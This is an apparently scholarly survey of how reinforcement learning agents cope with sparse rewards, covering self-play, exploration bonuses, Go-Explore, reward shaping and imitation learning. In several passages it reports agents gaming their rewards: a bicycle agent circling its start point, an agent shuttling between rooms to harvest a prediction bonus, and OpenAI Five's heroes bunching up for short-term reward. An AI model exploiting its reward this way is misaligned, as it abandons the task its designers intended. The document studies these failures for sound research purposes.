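Self-play keeps the reward from being sparse. On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues use, a player with a 200-point advantage wins 75% of games, or three for every loss. If those odds tripled with every further 200 points, a player 4,000 points weaker than its opponent would win about once in 3.5 billion games. A beginner that trained only against a champion would therefore almost never be rewarded, much as in the password tree. A beginner that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time from the start, and its opponent improves as it does.

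After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,300 years to play that many. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also used handcrafted features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

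In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, shogi and Go. It played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses. The chess training took nine hours, but 5,000 processors generated the games, so a single processor would have needed about five years.

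AlphaZero's main help was a perfect copy of the rules, the strongest form of access in Kakade's ranking. (AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent one.) MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), matched AlphaZero while searching with a model learned from experience instead of the given rules. It still needed a working game to play in and a list of legal moves at each turn.

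*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that agents trained by self-play can cycle through strategies and forget how to beat their earlier versions, although Silver and colleagues saw no such problem in Go. A common remedy is to train against a mixture of past versions, but this can weaken the curriculum. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), an agent for the card game Big 2 won 43.5% of its test games against a hand-written strategy after training against its current self, and 40.6% after training against saved versions of itself. Training only against the hand-written strategy also gave worse results than training against its current self, even though the test opponent was the same strategy.

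An evenly matched opponent also helps little if neither player can do anything yet. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls self-play a "perfect curriculum", but its simulated fighters also had a separate exploration curriculum to get them started. DeepMind first trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, on human games.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Most Atari games have no opponent that improves with the learner. The agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to a key to earn its first reward (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). DQN with ε-greedy exploration scored 0 in the game after 200 million frames.

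In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Plain PPO reached an average score of 2,497 with about two billion frames, or just over a year of continuous play. The later rewards are harder to reach because even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps to get from one to the next.

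A *novelty bonus* rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It isn't a shaped reward, because it contains no information about the goal. Since game screens rarely repeat exactly, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces visit counts with estimates that treat similar screens as partly familiar. After 50 million frames, an agent with this bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with two for an agent without it.

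Another approach gives the agent a bonus when it fails to predict the next screen. This can go badly wrong if the game contains randomness. In the version that Burda and colleagues used, the console sometimes repeats the previous action, so an agent near a doorway cannot predict which room it will be in next. Their agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms to collect the bonus, and scored 400.

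*Random network distillation* avoids this problem. One network has fixed random weights and converts each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the same screen, and its error is the bonus. The first network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the error shrinks as the second network trains on similar screens. An agent trained with this bonus averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. An agent trained only on the bonus, without access to the game's score, still found more than half the rooms.

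But the agent rarely finished the first level, which ends behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles short-term decisions but not choices that must be coordinated over a long time. The agent found no rewards in *Pitfall*, where they are even rarer.

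### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that earlier agents lost track of promising places and, when they tried to go back, took random actions that threw them off course. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same image as one situation. It repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to the state saved there, takes 100 random actions, and saves any new situations it reaches.

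An agent that can restore earlier states doesn't have to repeat a long sequence of actions correctly. In the 51-position combination lock, an agent that always went back to its furthest position would need only about 100 random actions to reach the end.

The exploration phase produces a list of actions, which may fail as soon as something unexpected happens in the game. So Go-Explore has a second phase, which trains a network on a version of the game with random disturbances. Training starts near the end of a successful run and moves to earlier starting points as the network improves. The runs serve as demonstrations, which Go-Explore found itself without using human play.

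Each exploration run took two billion frames. The second phase used the best results of ten runs and another ten billion frames, for a total of about 30 billion, or 16 years of continuous play.

| Method | Average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Help |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | None |
| PPO | 2,497 | None |
| Average human | 4,753 | |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | None |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Resets |
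| Go-Explore without resets | 97,728 | Hand-chosen description of the state |
| Go-Explore with both | 1,731,645 | Resets and hand-chosen description |

The hand-chosen description replaces the coarse image with the room, the character's position, the keys it holds and the level. With this description and resets, Go-Explore beat the human record of 1.2 million. The version without resets learns a policy for walking back to archived situations, and it also beat the average human in *Pitfall*. But Ecoffet and colleagues tested that version only with the hand-chosen description, so their results don't show how well it would explore from the screen alone. An earlier report, *Go-Explore* (2019), also acknowledges that Go-Explore did part of its training without the random disturbances that many competing agents faced throughout theirs.

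An experiment with a simulated robot arm gives clearer evidence that returning to earlier states is what matters. The arm earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a novelty bonus that used the same description of the state as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found successful sequences within 20 million frames, and after its second phase the arm performed the task reliably in 99% of runs. For a real arm, engineers could train the policy in simulation first.

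### Diamonds in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond must first collect wood, make tools from it, mine stone, and then find and smelt iron. The world is different in every episode, so memorising a route is useless. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, report that their agent Dreamer was the first to collect diamonds from scratch without human data. (OpenAI's earlier Minecraft agent, VPT, began from videos of people playing.)

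Dreamer trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then improves its policy on imagined episodes. This requires less interaction with the environment but more computation. All of its Minecraft agents found a diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. That is far less experience than Go-Explore needed, though finding a diamond once during training is much easier than finding one in every episode.

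The reward also provided considerable guidance. In each episode, Dreamer received 1 point the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. If the goal is the diamond, the other eleven points are shaped reward. They break one very long search into twelve shorter ones, like the small rewards along the grid path in the example by Dann and colleagues. The environment also let the agent craft an item with a single action and break blocks faster than a normal player. Dreamer therefore learned a long task without demonstrations, but it did not find the diamond from a single final reward.

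Dreamer learned from more than reward. Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on predicting rewards. The agent was still learning from its own experience, but it could learn from every screen, even in an episode without any reward.

### Training one agent on many tasks

Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, but trained a new agent for each. AlphaZero is likewise a general learning algorithm rather than a general agent. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

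DeepMind's XLand project aimed for the second of these. XLand is a simulated 3D world that generates its own landscapes and games, with goals such as standing near a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) reports that each agent in the final generation took 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks. Throughout training, the system chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Afterwards, the agents earned some reward in almost every new generated task that a human could do, and they coped with hand-written games they had never played, such as hide and seek.

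The successor, AdA, had to learn new rules during the test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team gave it several attempts at each task, with hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch. AdA used its memory of earlier attempts to work out a solution about as quickly as people did, with no change to its weights. Reward had trained it to experiment, but all its tasks used the same kinds of objects, movements and physics, so it could not have learned, for example, to write a program or answer a question about history.

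Researchers have also used reward to improve the learning algorithm itself. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a network to determine how agents update their policies and predictions. The researchers trained many agents on many games and adjusted the network to increase the reward the agents earned. The resulting rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on Atari and worked well on games that were not used to discover it. It makes learning faster, but a new agent that uses it still starts from random weights and learns only the environment it trains in.

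Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, argue that reinforcement learning still lacks a foundation model, a broadly pretrained model that can adapt to many tasks. They say that existing agents of this kind are trained on hand-picked families of environments. Their own prototype solves an unfamiliar 5 × 5 grid maze in a median of six episodes, compared with 1,205 for Q-learning. It learns this ability by copying optimal policies, precomputed by a program, for thousands of small random MDPs, rather than from reward. These MDPs have at most a few dozen states, and Zighem and Vie expect difficulty with much larger ones.

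### Pretraining without human data

Language models get much of their breadth from pretraining on human text. Some recent projects replace human-written problems with ones the model generates itself, but most still start from a pretrained language model. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts from random weights.

The system has two networks. A *generator* writes short computer programs that output sequences of bytes. A *learner* tries to predict each byte from the ones before it, just as a language model predicts the next token. The programming language can express any computation, so in principle the generator could produce any pattern that a computer can.

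Only the generator learns from reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it for sequences that the learner predicts poorly, but random bytes are hard to predict and the learner can't learn anything from them. They instead reward a program if training on its output would change the learner's weights in the same direction as the learner's recent training. Sequences that the learner already predicts well would hardly change the weights, and pure noise would change them in unrelated directions, so programs that produce either receive little reward. The generator also trains directly on its own high-reward programs and on small variations of them.

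The network that Cowsik and colleagues test on natural data is the learner, which trains entirely by prediction, without reward. Their system therefore shows that reward can be used to select useful material for a predictor, but not that reward alone can replace pretraining.

The material transfers to a surprising range of data. Without any training on natural examples, the learner's predictions improved on text, images, speech, music and DNA as self-play continued. The error followed the curve

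L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation and E is the error that remains however large C becomes. For text, α was 0.123, so halving the part of the error above E takes about 280 times as much computation. Training on real text has given similar or lower values of α. This means that self-play improves at a comparable rate, not that it reaches comparable accuracy. Cowsik and colleagues expect E to be higher without natural data, because no amount of self-play can teach the learner facts about the world.

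Self-play led to much faster progress than random programs in the same language, which suggests that the generator's reward matters. Sequences from random grammars worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. The learner could also pick up some new tasks from examples in its input. It learned to reverse strings with almost 100% accuracy, and it began to add numbers correctly after about eight examples.

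Self-play also reduced the amount of natural data needed in later training. A model that started from the self-play weights needed 320 million tokens of natural audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The self-play model's advantage in accuracy had mostly disappeared by the end of training, and the comparison doesn't include the computation used for self-play. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights. Cowsik and colleagues used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings, but not to train the networks.

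### How broad are the results?

| System | Experience | Main help | What one trained network can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 29 million games | Rules, self-play | Play Go |
| AlphaZero | 21 to 44 million games | Rules, self-play | Play one of three board games |
| Go-Explore | About 30 billion frames | Resets | Play one Atari game |
| Dreamer | 100 million steps | Milestone rewards | Collect items in Minecraft |
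| XLand agents | 200 billion steps | Generated tasks at a suitable level | Play many games in one kind of simulated world |
| Self-play pretraining | Up to 34 billion tokens | Training by prediction | Predict many kinds of data |

None of these systems has shown breadth comparable to that of a language model, which can write code, translate a letter and explain a legal term with the same weights. The XLand agents come closest among those that learn to act from reward, but they can only move around and handle objects in one type of simulation.

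All the successes came from tasks where a computer could generate experience much faster than real time and a program could score every attempt immediately and unambiguously. The speed made it practical to train on millions of games or billions of frames, which would not be practical if each episode required a patient, a customer or a laboratory.

Most of the systems also had a way to keep the next success within reach: the opponent in board games, the archive in Go-Explore, the list of milestones in Minecraft, and the choice of tasks in XLand. Self-play and the archive adjust automatically, but people wrote the milestones and designed the space of games from which XLand draws its tasks. Training a broad agent in the same way would require a much wider space of tasks, with a reliable score for each. Some of those tasks would also have to contain facts about the real world, since an agent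 that learns without human data can only discover such facts by interacting with something that depends on them.

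## What do shaped and step-by-step rewards add?

Dreamer's Minecraft milestones are a shaped reward. Another example is a score for the 50-keystroke password that counts the correct keys before the first mistake. With that score, an agent can learn the whole password after at most 50 failed episodes, because each first mistake reveals the right key for its position. An agent rewarded only at the end needs about 2^49 episodes for an even chance of finding the password.

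The program has to check every key separately to give this score. The reward reveals the password to the agent one key at a time, and whoever wrote the reward had to know the password. Extra points can also backfire if the agent gets more reward from collecting them than from doing the task.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a small example of reward shaping going wrong. A cyclist moves along a row of four positions towards a goal worth 100 points, and loses 1 point for each move. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move forward. The cyclist now earns 2 points for moving forward and loses 1 for moving back, so it gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no time limit, repeating this earns more than reaching the goal.

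Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state s, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for the cyclist. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 points for a move forward and subtract 3 for a move back. The cyclist therefore loses 2 points by going forward and back, the same as before shaping.

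The proof that this never changes the best policy takes only a few lines. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has potential 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays best and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

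The guarantee holds for useless potentials as well as good ones. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V*. With this potential, the best action in each state has a value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. In the password tree, V* is 1 for every correct beginning and 0 for everything else, so the agent loses a point at its first wrong key. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats this potential only as a model of a good signal, since the true values are unknown.

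Designers therefore approximate V*. Klassen describes a grid world in which each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent has to collect four flags in order, and the potential depends on how many it has collected and the estimated length of the trip. The designer has to know where the goal is, how far a typical move takes the agent, and which subgoals matter.

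Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping affects Q-learning the same way as adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. Given the same experience, a learner with shaping and a learner with those initial values make identical updates, and under ε-greedy exploration they choose actions with identical probabilities. This kind of shaping therefore acts as prior knowledge, much like pretrained weights.

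The equivalence also shows how a safe potential can still be a bad one. If the starting values are too low, an agent may need exponentially long to find the goal. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, because untried actions look attractive, as they do in R-max. A potential that is high everywhere can thus help the agent explore without containing any information about where the goal is. (In the password tree this would not help, because the number of states is itself exponential.)

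### How much exploration does shaping save?

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the invariance theorems show that shaping is safe, but not that it helps. It describes an early account of how shaping helps, from Laud and DeJong, who in 2003 defined the *reward horizon* as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If this number is small, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region of the environment rather than the size of the whole environment.

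In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analyse an optimistic agent that also receives a rough guess at V*. They assume that V* is at most β times the guess in every state, which caps what each action can be worth. Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10, and another action leads to a region where the guess is 4. If β is 2, the cap is 8, so the agent can give up on that action after a limited number of tries. If β is 3, the cap is 12, so the agent has to explore the region before ruling it out.

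The main term in the regret then depends on the number of states the guess doesn't rule out, instead of the total number. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is at one end, a good guess rules out about half the states. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where shaping helped a lot in a maze with a long corridor leading away from the goal, and much less in a maze with only one way to go. Moderate errors in the guess did little harm in open grids but slowed learning in corridors. The researchers made their guesses by computing the true values and distorting them, so the simulations show how much a guess helps but not how hard it is to obtain.

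An agent can also build a shaped reward from its own experience, without a designer. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses this in a problem where random play almost never succeeds. With the problem's two size parameters set to 50 and 10, the sample complexity is at least 2^49 with this shaping alone, 3,100 with an exploration bonus alone, and at most 62 with both. The shaping spreads what the agent learned from a success, so it doesn't help until the first success. A designer's reward can help earlier because its information comes from outside the agent's experience.

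### One score per episode or one per step

An *outcome reward* is one number for the whole episode, and a *process reward* is a score for each step, which the environment itself sometimes provides. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) ask what a learner loses if it sees only the episode's total.

It can lose almost everything, even in an environment with two steps whose dynamics it knows. The learner has a long list of arrows of length 1 in d dimensions, no two of which point in nearly the same direction. One of them is the secret target. The learner picks an arrow at the first step, and its second action has no effect. Let x be the inner product of its arrow with the target, which is 1 for the target itself and at most 2/3 for any other arrow. The expected rewards are

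- first step: (1 + x + b)/3
- second step: (1 − x)/3

where b is 1/3 if the learner picked the target and 0 otherwise.

x cancels in the total. Every wrong arrow gives 2/3 on average, however close it is to the target, and the target gives 7/9. A learner that sees only totals has to try the arrows one after another, as in the password tree. The list can contain 1.5^(d/2) arrows, which is about 640 million for d = 100, so the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with d.

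A learner that sees both rewards separately can estimate the target's coordinates by regression, because the second reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates plus a constant. This takes only about d²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms, which is a million for d = 100 and ε = 0.1. Doubling d quadruples the number of episodes but raises the number of arrows to about 4 × 10^17. The problem is hard for a learner that sees only the sum because adding the two rewards destroys the information about which wrong guesses were nearly right, not because of a long delay or unknown dynamics.

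Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome reward is enough when the coverability coefficient C is small, as it is for the combination lock. Their algorithm needs about CdH³/ε² episodes if the candidate functions have d parameters. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is only about H times the corresponding bound for GOLF, which receives a reward at every step, so the extra factor is about 50 for the 51-position lock. This result is consistent with the two-step problem, where C is at least the number of arrows because the learner can pick any arrow with certainty.

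The algorithm has to work out how much each step contributed. It follows its current policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy afterwards, and repeats this for every h. It then searches for a Q-function and a reward function that fit the data together. Fitting the rewards first can fail, as a small example shows:

| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
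| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Wrong model | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has only taken action 2, both rows predict the observed total of 0.39. A learner that settles on the wrong model rates action 2 higher and never tries action 1, so it never gets the data that would correct its mistake.

This guarantee, like GOLF's, assumes realizability and completeness. Chen and colleagues call the optimisation inside the algorithm computationally inefficient. In environments without randomness, a simpler algorithm does not need completeness. Another version learns only from comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two episodes. All these guarantees become useless when C is enormous, as it is for unrestricted text.

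### When the agent collects the bonus instead

Klassen's cyclist example is based on a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen quotes their report that it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that are not based on potentials.

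The same risk arises when a language model writes the reward, as in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026). A bonus that the agent can collect at every step may lead it to prolong the episode or avoid finishing. One-time milestone rewards, like those in Dreamer's Minecraft task, can't build up this way, but they can still change which course of action earns the most reward.

Even potential-based shaping can harm learning in practice, because the theorem covers only the best policy, not the one an agent reaches in limited time. *RECREG* (2026) tested an automated version on agents that had to obey safety rules in a small grid game. One agent settled on a suboptimal policy, and another settled on the safest policy available, which earned no reward. A different, cycle-based shaping method improved both agents.

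Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that designing and tuning the reward is often the main challenge in building a reinforcement learning system. Gupta and colleagues add that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping, and that some large projects, such as OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, rely on heavily handcrafted rewards with no guarantee.

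### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, or hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a game lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from their program, OpenAI Five. Each decision is a choice among 8,000 to 80,000 actions on average, depending on the hero. OpenAI Five started from random weights and trained for ten months with PPO and self-play. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although it could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

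The reward came from the team's knowledge of Dota 2. It had 21 components, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

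The designers had to balance the components. Killing an enemy hero, for example, carries a penalty of 0.6 because the gold and experience from the kill already bring a large reward. Heroes grow more powerful and collect more rewards as a game goes on, so the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After 45 minutes, the same amount of gold brings a tenth of the reward it did at the start. The designers also subtracted the other team's average reward, and gradually shifted each hero's reward from its own results to the team's.

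Berner and colleagues wrote the reward at the start of the project and made only minor changes later. OpenAI (2018) reports that one version defeated amateur players despite an unnoticed bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potentials, but they state that the guarantees of potential-based shaping do not apply. A higher reward sometimes did not mean a better chance of winning. At one point, all five heroes stayed together in one part of the map, which earned more reward in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere. The designers responded with the penalty for being in the wrong place, although a later test suggested that it had not been needed. Someone also discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Both versions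 earned about the same shaped reward, and Berner and colleagues think this is why training had not found the improvement.

The agent also had help from hand-written rules, which chose the items to buy and the abilities to improve. In training, a powerful monster started each game with a random amount of health, so that early agents could sometimes kill it and learn that it was worth attacking.

### What is left without the shaping?

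Two experiments with Dota 2 removed the intermediate rewards and kept only the result of the game. In a simpler one-on-one version, OpenAI found that the agent learned about ten times more slowly. It reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for the best agent with a shaped reward. In Berner and colleagues' small-scale test of the five-player game, the agent reached a rating of 155. On the scale used there, a hand-written program scores 100, and a gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. The full system eventually passed 250.

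These runs are better evidence about reward-only training than the victory over the world champions. The agents learned to play competently without shaping, probably because self-play made wins frequent enough to learn from. But the five-player test was too small to show how far training on results alone would have gone, and it kept the hand-written rules for buying items.

Shaped rewards vary in how much of the solution the designer supplies. In the password example, the designer supplies all of it. OpenAI Five's 21 reward components contain very little information compared with the network's 159 million parameters, and they don't specify how to win a fight or when to retreat. But they do identify which events in a 45-minute game are signs of progress and roughly how much each one matters. A learner that received only the final result would have to work this out from one win or loss per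 20,000 decisions.

Success with a shaped reward therefore shows that an agent can find a good policy when someone has chosen rewards to guide it, which is weak evidence that it could have done so without that guidance. OpenAI's team could write its list of rewards for Dota 2 because people already played the game well and knew what winning teams do. To train a broadly capable agent the same way, designers would need such a list for every kind of task, including tasks that nobody yet knows how to do.

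## What do demonstrations add?

One demonstration of a successful run on the 51-position lock contains the right action at each of the 50 positions where the agent has to choose. An agent that copies the run opens the lock in its first episode, while random play finds the same 50 actions about once in 10^15 episodes. A recording of someone typing the 50-key password helps just as much, even though no learner can reliably find that password from reward alone in a practical number of episodes.

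*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to copy a demonstrator. A network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. The learner needs neither a reward nor exploration, because it has a correct answer for every step. Demonstrations can also convey things that are hard to express as a reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

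### How much searching an expert saves

Theorists call the demonstrator an *expert*, whether it is a person or a program, and even if it is not the best possible.

Watching an expert can save a learner an exponential amount of exploration, even if the learner sees only what happened and not the expert's actions. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* for a tree with two actions and H steps. Any algorithm that learns from reward alone needs on the order of 2^H/ε² episodes to reliably find a nearly optimal policy. With one recording of the expert's observations, about H episodes are enough. In the password tree, for example, the learner can press a key and compare the resulting state with the recording. If they differ, the other key was right, so the learner needs at most one failed try per step.

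*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) considers an expert that can also tell the learner how good each action is. At the root of a tree, the expert's answer rules out half the leaves, and the next answer rules out half of the rest. The learner's regret is then at most of order ln S, where S is the number of states, while with reward alone it is at least of order √(SN) over N episodes. In general small environments, the improvement over a leading exploration algorithm is only a factor of about √(HSA), or roughly 70 for an environment the size of the lock.

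An expert can also remove the need for exponentially many samples when learning with linear features. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the expert's value function is exactly linear in the features and that the learner can return to the state it has just left. The algorithm, DELPHI, picks the most optimistic weights that fit the expert's answers so far. In each state, it looks for an action whose reward and next state agree with the value those weights predict. If there is none, it asks the expert what to do, and the answer gives a new equation for the weights. With d features, about d such equations are enough, as in Wen and Van Roy's result for exact features, so the number of questions does not depend on the horizon. The exploration done without the expert takes polynomially many samples.

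### Mistakes that compound

Behaviour cloning trains only on states that the expert visited. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, who stays near the middle of the lane. If a small error takes the car to the edge, the network has no examples of how to get back, so it is likely to make further errors.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell on this effect. If the network errs with probability ε per step in the expert's states, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. With 1,000 steps per episode and an error rate of one in 10,000, the network makes a mistake in just under 10% of episodes. If it recovered at once, it would lose about 0.1 steps per episode. If it never recovered,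 it would lose on average half of each episode in which it made a mistake, or about 50 steps per episode across all episodes, compared with the bound of 100.

Their remedy, DAgger, asks the expert for corrections:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

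The learner then earns at most about uHε less reward than the expert, where ε is now the error rate in states the learner itself visits. Here u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is five steps' worth of reward, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 0.5. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as H, and the bound is no better than before.

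Corrections take up an expert's time, so it matters whether they are necessary. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that recorded demonstrations alone can often do as well. Suppose the learner has a million deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks one that matches every demonstration. A candidate that would depart from the expert in at least 10% of episodes matches n demonstrations with probability at most 0.9^n. After 160 demonstrations, the chance that any such candidate still matches them all is below 5%. So with more than 95% probability, the chosen policy acts exactly like the expert in more than 90% of episodes. If returns are between 0 and 1, its average return is then less than 0.1 below the expert's, however long the episodes are.

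This argument assumes that the learner uses one policy for the whole episode. If it can choose a separate policy for each step, the number of candidate policies multiplies with every step, and the number of demonstrations needed again grows with H. Foster and colleagues prove that corrections cannot improve on their method without further assumptions. When they trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators' shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly as episodes got longer.

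The argument also fails if the expert's policy is not among the candidates, as when a small network copies a large one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find that corrections help in this case. An expert might choose between equally good routes by a complicated rule that a small network can't reproduce and doesn't need to. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for actions along the learner's own path and needs to represent only the expert's value function. They prove that no method based on recordings alone can succeed under this assumption unless the number of recordings grows with the number of states or the complexity of the possible expert policies. In their experiments, OVI had the largest advantage when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's.

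The value function is essential to this result. Li shows that a learner with only a set of policies gets no better guarantee from an expert outside that set, even if the expert reports the value of any action.

### Combining demonstrations with reward

Many organisations have logs of past behaviour, only some of it good. Behaviour cloning would copy the bad behaviour too. *Hybrid reinforcement learning* instead combines logged steps, including their rewards, with new experience.

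*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) does this with an algorithm called Hy-Q. In each round, Hy-Q fits a Q-function to all the old and new data by regression, working backwards from the last step. It then takes the actions with the highest predicted values and adds the results to its data. The logs of a successful run let the regression carry the reward back to the start. If the fitted function overrates some other action, the agent takes that action, and the new data corrects the error in the next round. Hy-Q therefore doesn't need an exploration bonus.

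The guarantee requires the logs to cover some high-quality policy, but the logs can contain plenty of bad behaviour too. The environment must have low *bilinear rank*, a structural condition related to Bellman rank, and the candidate Q-functions must be complete. Under these conditions, Hy-Q needs only ordinary regression, whereas Song and colleagues know of no computationally efficient algorithm that uses logs alone or interaction alone. They also cite a proof that logs do not reduce the worst-case amount of data needed in environments small enough for a table.

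In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Song and colleagues gave Hy-Q 100,000 logged steps, and it learned nearly ten times as fast as random network distillation. When half of the logged steps came from random play, behaviour cloning failed completely but Hy-Q still learned. A method that used only the logged steps failed even when all of them came from a good policy.

Another approach starts episodes from states along a demonstration. In the password tree, the agent could begin with the first 49 keys correct, find the last key in at most two tries, then start one key earlier. It would need at most 100 short episodes instead of about 2^49. Go-Explore used the same idea in its second phase, with runs it had found itself.

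*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) applies such restarts when the learner has demonstrations but no reward. The usual methods repeatedly guess a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and train a policy on it. Each round may take exponentially many episodes, but restarts reduce this to a polynomial number.

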